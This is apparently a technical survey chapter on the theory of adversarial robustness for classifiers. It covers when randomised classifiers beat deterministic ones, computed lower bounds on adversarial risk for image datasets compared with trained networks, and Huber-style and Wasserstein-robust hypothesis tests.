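Both the attacker and the designer need to randomise. If the attacker had to announce a single destination for each corner in advance, only two corners could coincide, and the designer could reduce the error to 1/3. If the designer had to announce a deterministic classifier in advance, the error would be at least 2/3. When both may randomise, the error is 1/2 whoever moves first. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues prove in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) that the order of moves never matters when both sides may randomise, for any number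 of classes and under mild conditions on the loss. This also holds when the designer can choose only from a limited family of classifiers. The attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the designer may only be able to get arbitrarily close to one.

### Why two classes don't need the coin

With two classes, the conflict hypergraph reduces to the graph used for the six points, which is bipartite because every edge joins a point of class 0 to a point of class 1. The largest matching sets the same limit for randomised and deterministic classifiers, because the values of q for two matched points sum to at most 1. The deterministic classifier built from the smallest cover already reaches this limit. The triangle isn't bipartite, so the König–Egerváry theorem doesn't apply, and its largest matching has one edge while its smallest cover has two points.

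*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives an argument that doesn't need finite data. For any randomised two-class classifier, let r(x) be the probability that it predicts 1 at x. Each α between 0 and 1 defines a deterministic rule that predicts 1 wherever r(x) is above α. This rule fails on an input of class 0 if the attacker can reach a point where r exceeds α. This happens for a share of α values equal to the highest r within reach, which is also the probability that the attacker fools the randomised classifier on that input. The same argument works for class 1, using the lowest r within reach. Averaged over α, the deterministic rules therefore do as well as the randomised classifier, so at least one of them is as good or better.

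With three classes, a single number no longer describes the classifier's probabilities, so the two-class argument fails. A deterministic classifier is safe on at most one corner of the triangle, so the q values of any average of deterministic classifiers sum to at most 1 if the attacker attacks each one separately. The best randomised classifier reaches a sum of 3/2 because the attacker has to choose one alteration before the random draw.

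### Which conflicts reward randomising

In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) look for the patterns of conflict that make randomising worthwhile. They show that finding the best deterministic classifier is a set packing problem, which means choosing points with as much total probability as possible but at most one from any hyperedge. The best randomised classifier solves the fractional version, which allows a fraction of a point to be chosen, such as half. This version is a linear program and easy to solve, while set packing is hard in general.

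Randomising can help only if the conflict hypergraph contains at least one of three structures:

- A clique without its hyperedge, meaning a set of points that all conflict in pairs but can't all meet, like the triangle with ε = 1.1.
- A hole, which is a ring of more than three points in which only neighbours conflict.
- An anti-hole, which is the reverse of a hole: the pairs that do *not* conflict form such a ring.

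A ring of five equally likely points, all from different classes, is a hole. A deterministic classifier can be safe on at most two of them, which can't be neighbours, so it is right 2/5 of the time. Tossing a coin between neighbours is right half the time. But a hole doesn't guarantee a gain from randomising. In a ring of four, a deterministic classifier can be safe on two opposite points, so it is already right half the time, and randomising can't improve on that. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues don't expect anyone to find a sufficient condition for a gain that a computer can check quickly.

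They prove that the gain from randomising can come arbitrarily close to 1/2, and the triangle suggests a simple way to see why. In nine dimensions, ten points can all be at distance 2 from each other. With ε = 1.1, an attacker can move any two of them to the same place, but no three, since any three form the same triangle as before. If the ten points belong to ten different classes, a deterministic classifier is right 10% of the time under attack, and a randomised one 50%.

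Examples like this depend on how the attacker's moves are limited. If each coordinate has its own limit, as in many attacks on images, then whenever every two points in a set can be moved to a common point, the whole set can be too. This is because the values each point can reach on a given coordinate form an interval, and intervals that overlap pairwise all share a value. So a clique without its hyperedge can't occur, although a ring of five points still can.

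### The dispute over randomised defences

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove that for every deterministic classifier with two classes, some mixture of two classifiers does better. The apparent conflict with the two-class result comes from how they define the loss. Their attacker must stay within the limit ε and also incurs a penalty, either for the share of inputs moved or for the average distance moved, and the designer's loss is the error rate minus this penalty. They acknowledge that without the penalty an equilibrium with a deterministic classifier can exist, but they call it trivial because it relies on an attacker who alters inputs even when this achieves nothing.

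A two-point example shows the effect of penalising the attacker for moving inputs. Class 0 lies at 0 and class 1 at 1, with equal probability, and ε = 0.5, so the inputs can meet only at 0.5. The attacker gains 1 for an error and loses λ for moving an input. A deterministic classifier must assign 0.5 to one class, so for any λ below 1 the attacker moves the other class's inputs there, and the error rate is 50%. A classifier that tosses a fair coin at 0.5 reduces the attacker's expected gain from each move to 0.5, before the penalty. With λ = 0.6, neither move is worthwhile, and the error rate falls to zero.

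With λ = 0.2, the attacker moves both inputs and the error rate stays at 50%. The measure used by Pinot and colleagues still improves, from 40% to 30%, but only because it subtracts a penalty for each input moved, and the attacker now moves two instead of one. A designer who cares only about errors gains nothing in this case.

Meunier and colleagues use a different two-class example to argue for randomising. Class 0 lies at 0, half of class 1 lies at −1 and the other half at 1, and ε is 1. One rule predicts class 1 only below −0.5, the other only above 0.5. Each has an adversarial risk of 100%, and choosing between them by coin flip lowers the risk to 75%. Randomising helps here because the designer is limited to these two rules, since always predicting the same class has a risk of only 50%.

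The 2023 paper by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues resolves much of the conflict by separating these cases. Its main tool is the matching penny gap, named after a game in which one player wins by guessing the other's hidden choice. For a given input, the gap is the share of a mixture's classifiers that the attacker can fool when using a separate alteration for each, minus the largest share that a single alteration can fool. The adversarial risk of a mixture is the average risk of its members minus the average gap. A mixture beats the best classifier in its family only if the average gap is larger than the difference between its members' average risk and that classifier's risk.

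In one of their two-class examples, no linear classifier has a risk below 1/3, but an equal mixture of two linear classifiers has a risk of 1/4. By the threshold argument, some deterministic rule outside the linear family must do at least as well as the mixture. For a mixture of finitely many classifiers, this rule is a weighted vote among them. For a classifier that adds random noise to its input, the rule predicts 1 when the noisy classifier's probability of predicting 1 is above some cut-off. The deterministic rule can take more computation, though, because a vote has to evaluate all the classifiers, while a random choice evaluates only one.

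Experiments with trained networks support randomisation less strongly than the theory does. Pinot and colleagues reported that a mixture of two networks classified 55% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) report in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that later work found existing methods for building such mixtures more vulnerable than originally claimed. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues include the training methods of both Pinot's and Meunier's groups among those that proved inadequate.

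### What the attacker knows about the coin

All these results assume that the attacker knows the classifiers and their probabilities but not the outcome of the random draw. In the triangle, an attacker who saw the outcome before moving an input would face a deterministic classifier, and the error rate would rise back to at least 2/3.

Repeated attempts also weaken the defence. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues mention work by Lucas and colleagues on attackers who can try several times and need to succeed only once. With two independent attempts against each corner of the triangle, the coin-tossing classifier is right both times for only a quarter of inputs. A classifier that always predicts the class of u is right for a third of them, however often the attacker tries. The designer could draw the answer for each place at random once and keep it, but the classifier would then be deterministic,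 and an attacker could learn it by sending queries.

### Transport among several distributions

For continuous data, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim replaced the pairing of two classes with transport among all the classes. The attacker sorts probability mass into groups. Each group contains equal amounts from one or more classes, all of which the attacker can move to a common point. A classifier can be right about only one class in each group, so the attacker minimises the total weight of the groups, where a group's weight is the amount it contains from any one of its classes. With two equally frequent classes, this gives an accuracy of ½ · (1 + D_ε), as before.

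García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, also state the problem in terms of moved distributions. The attacker moves the classes and then chooses a distribution of mass λ that has at least as much mass everywhere as each moved class. The smallest such λ matches the mass of the most common class at each point. Its total mass is therefore the accuracy of the Bayes classifier for the moved classes, and the best attack minimises this total.

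With a fixed budget, a small shift in the data can greatly change the lowest possible error. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) gives an example of three classes that can only just meet at a single point. Moving one class away even slightly puts it out of reach of both the others. If the classes are equally frequent, the lowest possible error then drops from 2/3 to 1/3. Kim and Kwon prove that, under certain conditions, the random fluctuations in the lowest risk computed from a sample approach a normal distribution. Their proofs rely on a movement cost that changes gradually with distance, while a fixed budget makes the cost jump from zero to infinity.

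### Losses other than the error rate

Most networks learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, −log q, where q is the probability the network gives the true class. García Trillos and García Trillos extend the theory to this and other convex losses, including the quadratic loss. For finite data, the problem is again a convex program over the same conflicts.

In the triangle with ε = 1.1, the lowest possible cross-entropy under attack is log 2 ≈ 0.69, reached when every q equals ½. Since −log q is never smaller than 1 − q, the older theory implied a lower bound of 0.5, but no classifier can achieve a cross-entropy that low. The new bounds are a fairer benchmark for a network trained with cross-entropy.

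The best classifier can depend on the loss. With class frequencies of 60%, 20% and 20%, always predicting the most common class minimises the error rate, but its cross-entropy is infinite because it gives the other classes a probability of zero. Cross-entropy is lowest when q is 0.6 for the common class and 0.4 for each of the others. A classifier that draws its answers from these probabilities is right 52% of the time under attack, while one that always takes the most probable class is right 60% of the time. With equal frequencies, drawing answers at random is more accurate, because taking the most probable class means breaking every tie in a fixed way, which lowers the accuracy from 1/2 to at most 1/3.

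## Image datasets: the computed optimum and what trained networks reach

Building a conflict graph requires only a list of inputs, their labels and a perturbation budget, so the method also works on photographs. The result is the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can have on that particular set of photographs. In 2019 and again in 2023, researchers compared this minimum with the error of networks trained to resist attacks, and both times the networks did much worse. It is less clear how much of the difference better training could remove, because the minimum for a few thousand images can be far below the minimum for the population they came from.

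### From photographs to a matching

A handwritten digit from MNIST is a list of 784 brightness values, and a colour photograph from CIFAR-10 is a list of 3,072, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The distance between two images is the ordinary Euclidean distance between their lists. Bhagoji and colleagues compute the optimum for two classes as follows:

1. Take k images of each class and measure the distance from every image of one class to every image of the other.
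2. Mark the pairs that are at most 2ε apart. (The midpoint of two images is itself a valid image, so the attacker can use it.)
3. Match as many images as possible along the marked pairs, using each image at most once.

If the largest matching has m pairs, D_ε is 1 − m/k and the lowest possible adversarial risk is m/(2k). Here is an invented example with three images of a 3 and three of a 7:

| | 7, first image | 7, second image | 7, third image |
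| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, first image | 5.1 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| 3, second image | 5.8 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| 3, third image | 8.6 | 5.5 | 9.4 |

With ε = 3, the cut is at 6 and three entries fall below it. Two of them involve the same 7, so only two pairs can be matched, and the lowest risk is 2/6 = 1/3. With ε = 2.6, only the entry 5.1 is below the cut, and the lowest risk is 1/6. For ε below 2.55, the lowest risk is 0.

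With 2,000 images per class, there are 4 million distances, and each matched pair adds 0.025 percentage points to the minimum. A standard routine in SciPy, a scientific software library, finds the matching.

When no pair is marked, a simple classifier reaches the minimum of 0 by giving every input the label of the nearest image in the set. An image that the attacker has moved by ε is still more than ε from every image of the other class, so the nearest image has the correct label.

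### Two classes at a time

Bhagoji and colleagues compared classes 3 and 7 in three datasets, with 2,000 training images per class. In the datasets' usual numbering, these are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They also trained networks adversarially, using a small three-layer network for the first two datasets and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Without an attack, the three-layer architecture was 99.9% accurate and ResNet-18 was 97% accurate.

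Bhagoji and colleagues attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes an image by a small step that raises the loss and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds the budget. The networks' error was above the computed minimum, and the gap widened as the budget grew. Training stopped converging beyond a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. They suspect that at these budgets the attacker can push a large share of the images close to the boundary.

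That explanation fits CIFAR-10 least well. Training failed on CIFAR-10 at the smallest budget, even though the attacker needs a much larger budget there than on the other two datasets to reduce every classifier to guessing. A budget of 1.5, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each value by only about 7 steps on the usual 0–255 scale.

The comparison used the networks' training images for both the networks and the minimum, so the gap reflects a failure to fit those images rather than a failure on unfamiliar ones. A stronger attack could only have made the gap larger.

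If the attacker has a separate limit for each pixel value, the minimum is almost always 0. The distance between two images is then the largest difference in any single value, so one clearly different value is enough to stop the attacker from making them identical. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the minimum becomes informative only when the limit reaches 0.5, where the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey and no classifier does better than chance.

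Pydi and Jog found the same for classes 3 and 5 in these three datasets and in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They sampled 5,000 images per class from each dataset except CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are cats and dogs, the minimum is still 0 at a limit of 40/255 per value. This means only that every cat image differs from every dog image by more than 80/255 in at least one of 3,072 values.

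Pydi and Jog doubt that the true minimum error is 0 at such large budgets, so they also computed a lower bound for noisy images. They replaced each image with a normal distribution centred on it, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and matched the centres. If two such distributions are a distance d > 2ε apart, their lowest possible error is Q((d/2 − ε)/σ), where Q is the upper tail of the standard normal distribution. Averaging this error over the matched pairs gives a lower bound for the whole set. With σ equal to half the mean distance between images of the two classes, the bound for CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean budget of 3 is 25%, compared with 0 for the original images.

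This noise is very large. For a pair at the mean distance, the formula gives an error of Q(1), or about 16%, even without an attack. The 25% also implies that σ is about 9, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and nobody could recognise a cat in an image with that much noise. Pydi and Jog present the figure as a limit on any algorithm whose designer adds such noise to the training images. But it limits the error on noisy images, and a network trained on noisy images can be used on clean ones.

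### Three classes and ten classes

For more than two classes, the linear program over the conflict hypergraph replaces the matching. Dai and colleagues solved it for the digits 1, 4 and 7 in MNIST and for planes, birds and ships in CIFAR-10, using 1,000 images per class and Euclidean perturbation budgets. They trained networks with TRADES, which did better here than ordinary adversarial training, and attacked them with a method from AutoAttack, a widely used collection of strong attacks.

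On CIFAR-10, the trained network's error was near 60% at a budget for which the optimum is near 0. This is only slightly better than the 67% error of a classifier that always predicts "plane". Larger networks helped a little at small budgets but not at large ones. The gap between the trained network's error and the optimum was much wider than in earlier work with two classes.

With all ten classes and the full training sets, the linear program is too big to solve, so Dai and colleagues bounded the optimum from above and below. For the lower bound, they kept only the constraints on groups of two, three or four images, which loses little at small budgets. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 3, an attacker can make the images identical within each of about 3 million triples and 10 million groups of four, but adding all those constraints did not change the bound. In the three-class problems, triples made a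 difference only once the optimum had passed 40%. They must matter eventually because a bound from pairs alone can't exceed 50%, since being right about every image half the time satisfies every constraint on a pair.

For the upper bound, Dai and colleagues adapted the Caro–Wei argument from graph theory. It puts the images in random order and keeps each one that comes before all the images it conflicts with. No two of the kept images conflict, so a deterministic classifier can classify them all correctly under adversarial perturbation. An image with d conflicts is kept with probability 1/(d + 1), and the sum of these probabilities is the average number of images kept. At least one order keeps that many or more. They use a weighted version to favour images that the linear program already treats as easy.

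At small perturbation budgets, the lower and upper bounds nearly meet, so the optimum for the training set is known quite precisely. The upper bound comes from a deterministic classifier, so randomising can gain hardly anything at these budgets. The upper bound rises steeply from about ε = 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, where it becomes too loose to reveal much about the optimum.

Combining the optima of all 45 two-class problems gives a lower bound that takes less compute. This bound is much looser, because it corresponds to an attacker who must reveal two candidate classes before seeing the image.

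Adversarially trained networks had errors well above even the upper end of the computed range. Dai and colleagues also looked up the best certified networks on a leaderboard. For each image counted as correct, a certified network comes with a proof that no alteration within the budget changes the answer.

| Dataset | Euclidean budget | Error of the best certified network (2023) | Lowest possible error on the training images |
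| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% | 0 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% | 0 |

Certified error somewhat overstates a network's weakness, since it counts safe images that the method failed to prove safe. But a certified error of 80% is still not far from the 90% error of a classifier that gives every image the same label.

The networks in these comparisons date from 2019 and 2023, so the size of the gap may not hold for newer ones. The minima depend only on the images and the perturbation budget, so newer networks don't change them. Dai and colleagues leave open whether the networks were unable to represent a better classifier or training failed to find one, and they suggest trying larger networks, more data and softer labels.

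### What a minimum of zero is worth

The nearest-image classifier reaches the minimum of 0 by memorising the dataset, so it is not guaranteed to do well on new images. A minimum of 0 also doesn't guarantee that any classifier can do well on them, because the minimum can be 0 even if the two classes are impossible to tell apart.

Suppose both classes follow the same standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions. Every classifier then has an error of 50%, with or without an attack. But two random draws are typically about 78 apart, give or take 1, and even the closest of the 25 million pairs from two samples of 5,000 are about 73 apart. The matching therefore gives a minimum error of 0 for every budget up to about 36.

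Wrong labels can also leave the computed minimum unchanged. Suppose a random tenth of the images in a two-class dataset have the wrong label. If no two images lie within 2ε of each other, whatever their classes, the computed minimum is still 0, but no classifier can have an error below 10% on new images with the same rate of random label errors.

The minimum error computed from a random sample is on average no higher than the true minimum for the population. The best classifier for the population has, on average, the same error on the sample as on the population, and the best classifier for the sample does at least as well on the sample. The computed minimum tends to rise as the sample grows.

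Apart from random variation, a high computed minimum therefore shows that the budget is too large for any classifier to resist the attack, on these images or on the population. Bhagoji and colleagues recommend using the bound to judge whether a budget is large or small. This works for ruling out large budgets, but a minimum of 0 doesn't establish that a budget is small enough to be resisted. The gap between a network and the computed minimum likewise tends to overstate how far the network could improve on new images.

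The gap is still good evidence about fitting, because a network that can learn its unaltered training images almost perfectly fails to learn the same images with a small margin around each, even though a classifier that does so exists. Richardson and Weiss's synthetic faces are better evidence that training misses classifiers that are robust on the population, but only for a distribution they chose.

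### What a sample says about the population

In September 2026, Kim and Kwon published two central limit theorems for the lowest adversarial risk. A central limit theorem describes how an estimate varies from sample to sample when the samples are large. These two theorems also help separate random variation from the systematic error just described.

Under the first theorem, the computed minimum is approximately normally distributed around its own average, with variance approximately equal to the variance of g divided by n. Here g is a score for each labelled input that corresponds to q_v in the linear program, so its average is one minus the lowest risk. The variance is approximately what it would be if the classifier had been fixed in advance and only the test images were random. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, their standard deviation is at most ½, so with 10,000 images the standard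 error is at most half a percentage point.

So random variation is a minor problem for datasets of the usual size. But the minimum varies around its average over samples of that size, not around the true value for the population. In the example with two identical normal distributions, repeated samples would all give 0, although the true value is 50%.

The second theorem removes this bias by adding random noise with a smooth density to both the sample and the population. The minimum for the noisy sample then varies around the true minimum for the noisy population. As with Pydi and Jog's noisy images, the result applies to the noisy data rather than the original images. The theorem also holds only in the limit of large samples and doesn't specify how many images are enough.

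Neither theorem covers the minima computed by matching, because both replace the fixed budget with a penalty that increases smoothly with distance, such as (distance/ε)^p with p above 1. The penalty resembles a fixed budget more closely as p grows, but the theorems apply to each p separately. Both also hold only if the score g is unique. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes with densities and connected supports, provided that the best attack leaves some of the mass unpaired, but it remains an assumption for ten classes.

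Kim and Kwon also bound how much worse the best classifier for a sample of n images performs on the population than the best classifier for the population itself. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, this gap is on average at most a constant times n^(−1/d). Halving the bound takes 2^d times as many images, which is infeasible for d = 3,072. If the images vary in only 20 dimensions, it still takes about a million times as many. The true gap may shrink faster than the bound, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the nearest-image classifier to do well on new photographs.

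### Estimated ceilings on robust accuracy

The matching doesn't account for uncertainty about an image's class. Zhang and Sun (2024) include this uncertainty in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* and examine how the Bayes error changes when a classifier must also be correct on all nearby inputs. Using the distribution of each class and where the classes border each other, they estimate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 67.49%.

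The best certified accuracy in their comparison rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. If the estimate is right, this increase was about two thirds of the possible improvement over the 2017 result. These figures are consistent with the certified errors of 60% and 80% that Dai and colleagues quote, because certified accuracy depends heavily on the perturbation budget.

The ceiling needn't contradict the computed minimum of 0 either, because the ceiling applies to the population and the minimum to a finite list of images. But the ceiling depends on an estimate of the probability of each class near an image, which is hard to check because a dataset with one label per image doesn't show these probabilities directly. If the estimate smooths too much, the classes appear to overlap more than they really do and the ceiling is too low, while too little smoothing gives a minimum of 0 again.

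Most of the estimated 32.5% loss must come from pairs of images that belong to different classes but lie within the attacker's reach of each other. The matching finds hardly any such pairs among the training images at small budgets, but they may still exist in the population, which contains far more photographs. Mislabelled or ambiguous photographs can't account for most of the loss, because ordinary networks make few errors on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, as the 97% for cats and horses illustrates.

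If this ceiling follows from the data alone, it applies to every classifier at the same budget, certified or not, so a single classifier could refute it. A certified accuracy clearly above 67.49% would show that the estimate is too low. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so an excess of 2 points would be convincing. High accuracy against known attacks would be weaker evidence, because a better attack might lower it.

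*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers classifiers that may misclassify a small share of the permitted perturbations of each input. Even the best such classifier has an error at least as large as the Bayes error for full robustness within a much smaller neighbourhood. Where the classes overlap, allowing rare failures therefore lowers the unavoidable error but does not eliminate it.

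*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) studies the limits of adversarial robustness using scaling laws and an evaluation with human participants. A scaling law is a curve fitted to the results of many training runs and extrapolated to larger networks and datasets. A plateau in robust accuracy along such a curve is a forecast for one training method, and a different method may have a different curve.

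In the theory of the optimum, a person is one more classifier, so human accuracy on altered images shows that at least that accuracy is attainable, but not whether another classifier could do better. Human judgements matter more for choosing the label. If people see a different object in an altered photograph, some of the error that no classifier can avoid is a reason to choose a smaller perturbation budget rather than a weakness to repair.

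## A known fraction of bad data, or a shift of known size

Inputs can also change without anyone reacting to the classifier, for example when sensors fail or clerks mistype numbers. The designer often can't predict the change in detail but has some idea of its size, and can look for the classifier with the lowest error under the worst change of that size. The best classifier depends on whether size means the share of inputs that are corrupted or the average distance inputs move.

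### A fraction of each class replaced by anything

Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, worked with the share of bad inputs. In his contamination model, a share δ of each class is bad data with any distribution at all, and the rest follows p0 or p1 as before. In the worst case, every bad input lands where the classifier gets it wrong. If R is the classifier's error rate on clean data, then

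worst-case error rate = (1 − δ) · R + δ

This worst-case error rate is lowest when R is lowest, so the Bayes classifier is still the best rule. For the bell curves N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) with δ = 0.05, its error rate rises from 15.9% to 20.1%. The designer doesn't have to change the cut-off or know anything about the bad data.

The formula doesn't apply to a rule that always gives the same answer, because bad data can't cause such a rule to make extra errors. With equally frequent classes, a constant rule is wrong half the time, and the Bayes classifier does better until δ reaches about 41%. With unequal frequencies, the constant rule can become better at a much smaller δ. If class 0 is nine times as common as class 1, the Bayes classifier's error rises from 7.0% to 11.7% when 5% of the data are bad, while always predicting 0 has an error of 10%. In this case the constant rule is better once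 δ exceeds about 3.2%.

Huber also solved a version in which each class can become any distribution within total variation distance δ of the original. The change can then fall entirely on inputs that the classifier would have got right, so the worst-case error is R + δ, or 20.9% for the bell curves. The best rule is again the Bayes classifier.

### Several inputs from one source

Bad data matter much more when the designer combines several inputs that all belong to the same class, such as repeated readings from one instrument. On clean data, the best rule multiplies the likelihood ratios of the inputs and compares the product with 1. For the bell curves, this rule predicts 1 when the sum of the inputs is at least 0, so one bad reading of −1,000 can outweigh hundreds of ordinary readings around 1.

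With 5% bad data, ten independent readings have a 40% chance of including at least one bad one. The product rule's worst-case error is therefore 40%, twice as high as with a single reading. With 14 or more readings, its worst-case error is higher than that of a coin toss.

Huber's remedy is to clip each likelihood ratio to the range from a lower limit c′ to an upper limit c″, so that any value outside the range is replaced by the nearer limit. For the bell curves with δ = 0.05, c′ is 0.150 and c″ is 6.65. The rule then amounts to clipping each reading to the range from −0.947 to 0.947 and adding up the results.

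| Readings per decision | Product rule, clean data | Product rule, worst 5% bad data | Clipped rule, worst 5% bad data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15.9% | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 23.6% | about 5% |
| 10 | 0.08% | 40.2% | about 1% |
| 20 | below 0.001% | 64.2% | about 0.05% |

Clipping reduces accuracy only slightly when the data is clean. With ten clean readings, the clipped rule errs about 0.14% of the time, compared with 0.08% without clipping. As δ grows, the two limits move towards 1 and the clipped rule becomes increasingly like a majority vote on the signs of the readings. When about 41% of the data is bad, the limits meet and the readings carry no usable information.

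### Least favourable pairs

The limits come from a pair of contaminated distributions, q0 and q1, that are as hard to tell apart as the model allows. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, set out Huber's construction. For class 0 it is

q0(x) = (1 − δ) · p0(x) where p1(x)/p0(x) is below c″, and (1 − δ) · p1(x)/c″ elsewhere

The bad inputs of class 0 all fall in regions typical of class 1, spread so that the likelihood ratio there is exactly c″. The value of c″ makes the total probability of q0 equal to 1. The construction of q1 swaps the classes and uses c′ in place of c″. Dividing q1 by q0 gives the original likelihood ratio clipped at c′ and c″, so the clipped rule is the ordinary best test between q0 and q1.

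Huber proved that q0 and q1 are a least favourable pair, meaning that no other contaminated distributions give the clipped test a higher error rate on either class. Since no test can beat the clipped one on this pair, none has a lower worst-case error. The pair is fixed in advance, so a shift chosen without knowing the classifier can cause as much error as one chosen in response to it.

Huber's test for a stream of data multiplies clipped ratios until the product leaves a chosen interval. He didn't explain how to choose the interval for a given false-alarm rate. Saha and Ramdas adjust the product so that, under class 0, its expected value never exceeds 1 even with bad data. Ville's inequality then gives at most a 5% chance that the product ever exceeds 20. The user can therefore check the product after every reading and stop at any time, and the guarantee holds even if the bad data depend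 on earlier readings.

Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, showed which other kinds of uncertainty allow such a pair. For a set of possible distributions, let w(A) be the highest probability that any of them gives to the region A. Their condition is that, for all regions A and B,

w(A or B) + w(A and B) ≤ w(A) + w(B)

A function of this type is a 2-alternating capacity. Under contamination, w(A) is (1 − δ) · p(A) + δ for every non-empty A, a special case of Buja's formula for contamination and total variation together. The condition holds because all the bad data can fall in A or in B, but not in both if they don't overlap. When both classes have sets of this type, one fixed pair of distributions is enough, and the best test is an ordinary likelihood ratio test between them. Huber and Strassen also proved that the condition is in a certain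 sense necessary. Their proof didn't cover contamination on an unbounded space, but later work did.

The condition also holds for an attacker who can move each input by up to ε, because the highest probability the attacker can give a set A is p(A^ε). Pydi and Jog use this to connect adversarial risk to Huber and Strassen's theory.

### A limit on the average move

A designer may know only how far inputs move on average. The possible distributions of a class then form a Wasserstein ball of radius ε, which contains every distribution reachable from the original by moving inputs an average distance of at most ε.

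Suppose class 0 is uniform between 0 and 1, class 1 has all its mass at 0, and ε is 0.3. If each input can move by at most 0.3, the rule that predicts 1 up to and including 0.3 always gets class 1 right. It fails only on class 0 inputs that start at 0.6 or below, so its error rate is 30%. Only 40% of class 0 lies more than 2ε from 0, so D_ε is 0.4 and no rule can do better.

If 0.3 limits only the average, the worst shift makes the classes identical. It halves every input of class 0, an average move of 0.25, so that the class becomes uniform between 0 and 0.5. It also spreads class 1 evenly over the same interval, which again takes an average move of 0.25. Every rule now has an error rate of 50%. Pydi and Jog use the same two classes to show that the second limit is weaker. (They set the budget at 0.75, but at that budget their own theorem gives 50% for both limits.)

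The difference is even larger for small budgets. In this example, for ε up to 0.25, the lowest worst-case error is ε when the limit applies to each input and √ε when it applies to the average. With ε = 0.01, these errors are 1% and 10%. At that budget, the worst shift under the average limit moves only the fifth of class 0 closest to 0 and an equal share of class 1.

The designer has to randomise to reach 10%. The best rule always predicts class 1 at 0, and the probability of predicting class 1 falls linearly to zero at 0.2. Moving an input by a distance s then raises its chance of error by at most 5s, so an average move of 0.01 adds at most 5 percentage points to the error of each class. Without a shift, the rule errs on 10% of class 0 and never on class 1, so the worst-case errors are 15% and 5%, or 10% on average. The best fixed cut-off, 0.1, has a worst-case error of 17.1%. Inputs close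 to the cut-off need only a tiny move to cross it, which leaves more of the allowed average distance for moving others. When every input has its own limit, distance left over from one can't be used to move another, so the designer doesn't need to randomise with two classes.

### Tests built from samples

So far the designer has known p0 and p1, but Huber's construction fails if only samples are available. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Gao and Xie, 2021) points out that the likelihood ratio computed from raw samples is zero or infinite at every training input that doesn't appear in both samples. The least favourable pair then just moves a share δ of each sample onto the other, and the resulting test has no basis for classifying a new input that falls between the training inputs.

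Wasserstein balls avoid this because they include distributions with mass near the training inputs as well as on them. Limiting the largest distance that any mass moves, rather than the average, creates a different problem. Pydi and Jog cite an observation by Bertsimas and colleagues that if the true distribution is unbounded, some of its mass always lies beyond any fixed distance from the sample. No finite limit on the largest move is then large enough to include the true distribution. A limit on the average move can be, because a small amount of mass far away adds little to the average.

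In *Robust Hypothesis Testing Using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2018) put such a ball around the sample from each class and look for the two distributions, one from each ball, that are hardest to tell apart. This search over infinitely many distributions reduces to a convex program whose variables are how much mass to move from each training input to each other one. The program can ignore the points between two training inputs, because moving mass from both to a point in between saves no total distance compared with moving it all the way from one to the other. It uses only the distances between training inputs, and its size doesn't depend on the number of coordinates.

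Gao and colleagues replace the error rate with a convex loss, which makes their test nearly optimal. Xie and colleagues later solved the problem exactly by allowing randomised tests. In their example, one class has a single training input at −2, the other has two at 1 and 3, and both balls have radius 1. The best test assigns an input at 1 to the first class with probability 0.4. Its worst-case error, averaged over the two classes, is 30%, while no fixed cut-off gets below 50%. They combine several new inputs by voting, and prove that the worst-case error falls exponentially with the number of inputs, provided the two worst-case error rates for a single input add up to less than one half.

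Gao and colleagues tried their method on accelerometer readings from phones in people's pockets. The task was to detect quickly when someone changed activity, for example from jogging to walking. At the same rate of false alarms, the robust test had a shorter average delay over 100 sequences than a Hotelling control chart, a traditional method that looks for changes in the mean and covariance. The comparison doesn't show how much the balls contributed, because a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the data could have an advantage here even with a radius of zero.

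### Training a classifier for the worst distribution in a ball

Distributionally robust classification applies the same idea to classifiers with adjustable weights. It minimises the highest average loss over all distributions in a ball around the training data, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data alone. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes this as a change of mindset from the average case to the worst case.

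For some losses, the worst case has a simple formula. If the loss is linear in the input, then

worst-case average loss = average loss on the training data + radius · slope

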